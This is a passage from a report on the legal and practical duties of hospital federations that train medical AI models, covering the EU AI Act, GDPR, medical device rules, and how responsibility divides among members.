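Peltonen and Chomutare describe one such project, in which they took part. From 2022 to 2025, nine institutions in Finland, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Estonia built a network on NVIDIA FLARE to train language models on clinical notes in several languages. The models were meant to detect medical implants and harmful drug reactions.

Much of the work had little to do with training. Configuring firewalls took weeks. Every site needed someone who could run and debug the software, whereas a central system might need only one engineer. The partners spent months on a code of conduct because their institutions wanted formal rules on risk and liability. Doctors, lawyers and computer scientists also understood "data quality" differently.

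Computing power can also vary, from a single graphics processor at one site to a cluster at another. Peltonen and Chomutare warn that richer institutions may come to dominate, and suggest letting some partners contribute only data or expertise. Nobody had a good answer to the question of who would own a model trained by several institutions in several countries.

The commentary calls the network a success because the nine institutions managed to work together. It gives no accuracy figures for the models and no breakdown of the costs. It is good evidence of which obstacles such a project meets, but not of how much delay each one caused. It also doesn't show that the technical problems are solved, since a project held up by firewalls and contracts may never reach the stage where it could encounter a poisoned update.

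### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on providers of "high-risk" systems. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Most medical software that informs diagnosis or treatment is high-risk. Software that scores people's creditworthiness is also high-risk, except when it is used to detect financial fraud. The Act does not cover systems that exist only for scientific research.

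Three of its articles bear directly on the weaknesses of federated learning:

- **Data governance (Article 10):** Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must also examine them for bias.
- **Transparency (Article 13):** Users must get enough information to interpret the output and use it properly, including the system's accuracy and known risks.
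- **Robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15):** The provider must take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as data poisoning.

Article 15 also lists model poisoning, but defines it as corrupting pre-trained components used in training, which doesn't quite describe a malicious update. It would still be hard to argue that a provider can ignore such updates, because the article has a general requirement that systems be resilient against outsiders who exploit their weaknesses.

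The Act's preamble supports technology that brings algorithms to the data instead of copying the data, but states that the data governance rules still apply. A provider must therefore show that the records are of good quality even if they stay at the hospitals.

In the original Act, these duties apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as credit scoring and from 2 August 2027 to products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, respectively. A month later it proposed changing how the Act covers medical devices. A project should therefore check the current consolidated text before relying on any of these dates.

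### Whether updates and models are personal data

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies to any information about an identifiable person and has stricter rules for health data. A hospital that trains on patient records is processing personal data even if the records never leave the building. It is less clear whether the update and the finished model are also personal data.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in its Opinion 28/2024 that a finished model trained on personal data is anonymous only if people are very unlikely to be able to extract that data from it, directly or through queries, by any means they could reasonably be expected to use. Regulators have to decide this case by case. The Swedish authority's concern about the heart-failure project followed similar reasoning.

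Whether an update is personal data can also depend on who holds it. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, that data with names replaced by codes are not automatically personal data for a recipient who cannot identify anyone. By the same logic, a single hospital's update could be personal data for a server that can reconstruct records from it and link them to patients. The sum of thousands of phones' updates, with enough noise added, is much more likely to be anonymous. The attacks and defences in earlier sections are therefore legally relevant, because they help to establish whether a recipient could reasonably identify someone.

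Hospitals that decide together why and how to train a model are usually joint controllers, who must agree on who handles each duty. Peltonen and Chomutare call such agreements fragile because the GDPR was not written for distributed learning and countries interpret it differently. The European Health Data Space regulation, in force since March 2025, will introduce a common permit system for reusing health records, but most of those rules apply only from March 2029.

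### Medical device rules and voluntary standards

A model that helps diagnose or treat patients usually counts as a medical device. In the EU, its manufacturer needs clinical evidence, a risk management process and a plan for monitoring the device in use. Hospitals can make devices for their own use under lighter rules, but only if they don't transfer the devices to another legal entity. A federation that sends its finished model to several hospitals would probably not qualify for the lighter rules.

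A model that is retrained every month is no longer the one the regulator assessed. The US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers describe planned changes in advance and then make them without a new application. A federation would have to specify, among other things, how it will test each new version, which is difficult if the members change.

Current practice falls short of these requirements. *From Data to Value* (Garcia Santa Cruz, Shoshtarian Malak and colleagues) compared federated research in medical imaging with what regulators and health systems expect. It found few plans for tracking versions or monitoring models after release, and little testing over time on patients from new hospitals. It rated six of seven gaps as severe, but any gap mentioned in at least three studies counted as severe, so the rating measures how often researchers raise a problem rather than how much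 harm it does.

NIST's guidance is voluntary. Organisations that follow its AI Risk Management Framework identify, measure and manage risks. NIST's report on attacks describes poisoning and privacy leaks in detail. Bottomly and colleagues combined the framework with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, to decide how closely a hospital should review a federated project. Projects with sensitive data and complex models get the strictest review.

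The illustrative scheme rates linear models as low-risk because they are simple. This rating makes sense for overseeing a model's behavior but less sense for protecting privacy, because a linear model's updates can be much easier to invert than those of a large image model.

### Who could meet each duty in one hospital federation

Suppose five European hospitals train a model that outlines tumours. One of them, the coordinator, runs the server, which uses secure aggregation. It will supply the finished model to the other four under its own name, so it is probably both the provider under the AI Act and the manufacturer of a medical device.

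| Duty | Who has the necessary access | Who lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Find wrong labels and missing records | Each hospital, for its own data | The coordinator |
| Show that the data represent future patients | Nobody alone; all five must share summary figures | Each hospital on its own |
| Detect a malicious or faulty update | Nobody, while secure aggregation hides the updates | The coordinator, which sees only the sum |
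| Keep a record of model versions and rounds | The coordinator | The other four, unless it shares the record |
| Explain the model's limits to doctors | The coordinator, with test results from every site | Any hospital that has only its own results |
| Remove a patient's influence from the model | The patient's hospital can delete the record, and the coordinator can restart training | Either of them alone |
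| Notice failures after release | The hospitals that use the model | The coordinator, unless they report them |
| Fix flaws in the software | Each site, for its own installation | The coordinator, for the other four |

The coordinator carries most of the legal responsibility but, if the hospitals are the same size, cannot see four-fifths of the data. A contract can narrow this gap by requiring each hospital to check its labels, keep versions of its data, report incidents and admit an auditor, but the coordinator still has to rely on what the hospitals report. According to NVIDIA, FLARE by design prevents the central server from overriding a site's decisions about which jobs may run or which privacy filters apply.

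Secure aggregation puts the duty to protect patients' data in conflict with the duty to detect poisoned updates. The coordinator could turn secure aggregation off, but that would make it easier to argue that the coordinator is handling personal data. It could keep secure aggregation and add norm proofs, which catch only updates whose norm is too large. Or it could inspect the updates inside trusted hardware, which FLARE supports. For a federation of five members, the last option probably fits both duties best, but no regulator appears to have endorsed it.

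Explanations are another weak point. The coordinator can report accuracy for each hospital and describe which patients the model has not been tested on. It would need shared reference data to produce attribution scores that doctors can compare across sites. Article 13 does not prescribe a particular method, so accurate figures for each site and patient group may help more than attribution scores in meeting it.

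If the five hospitals are joint controllers, the GDPR allows a patient to take a request to any of them, however they have divided the work. A hospital could therefore receive a request to erase a patient's data from a model that it did not release and cannot retrain.
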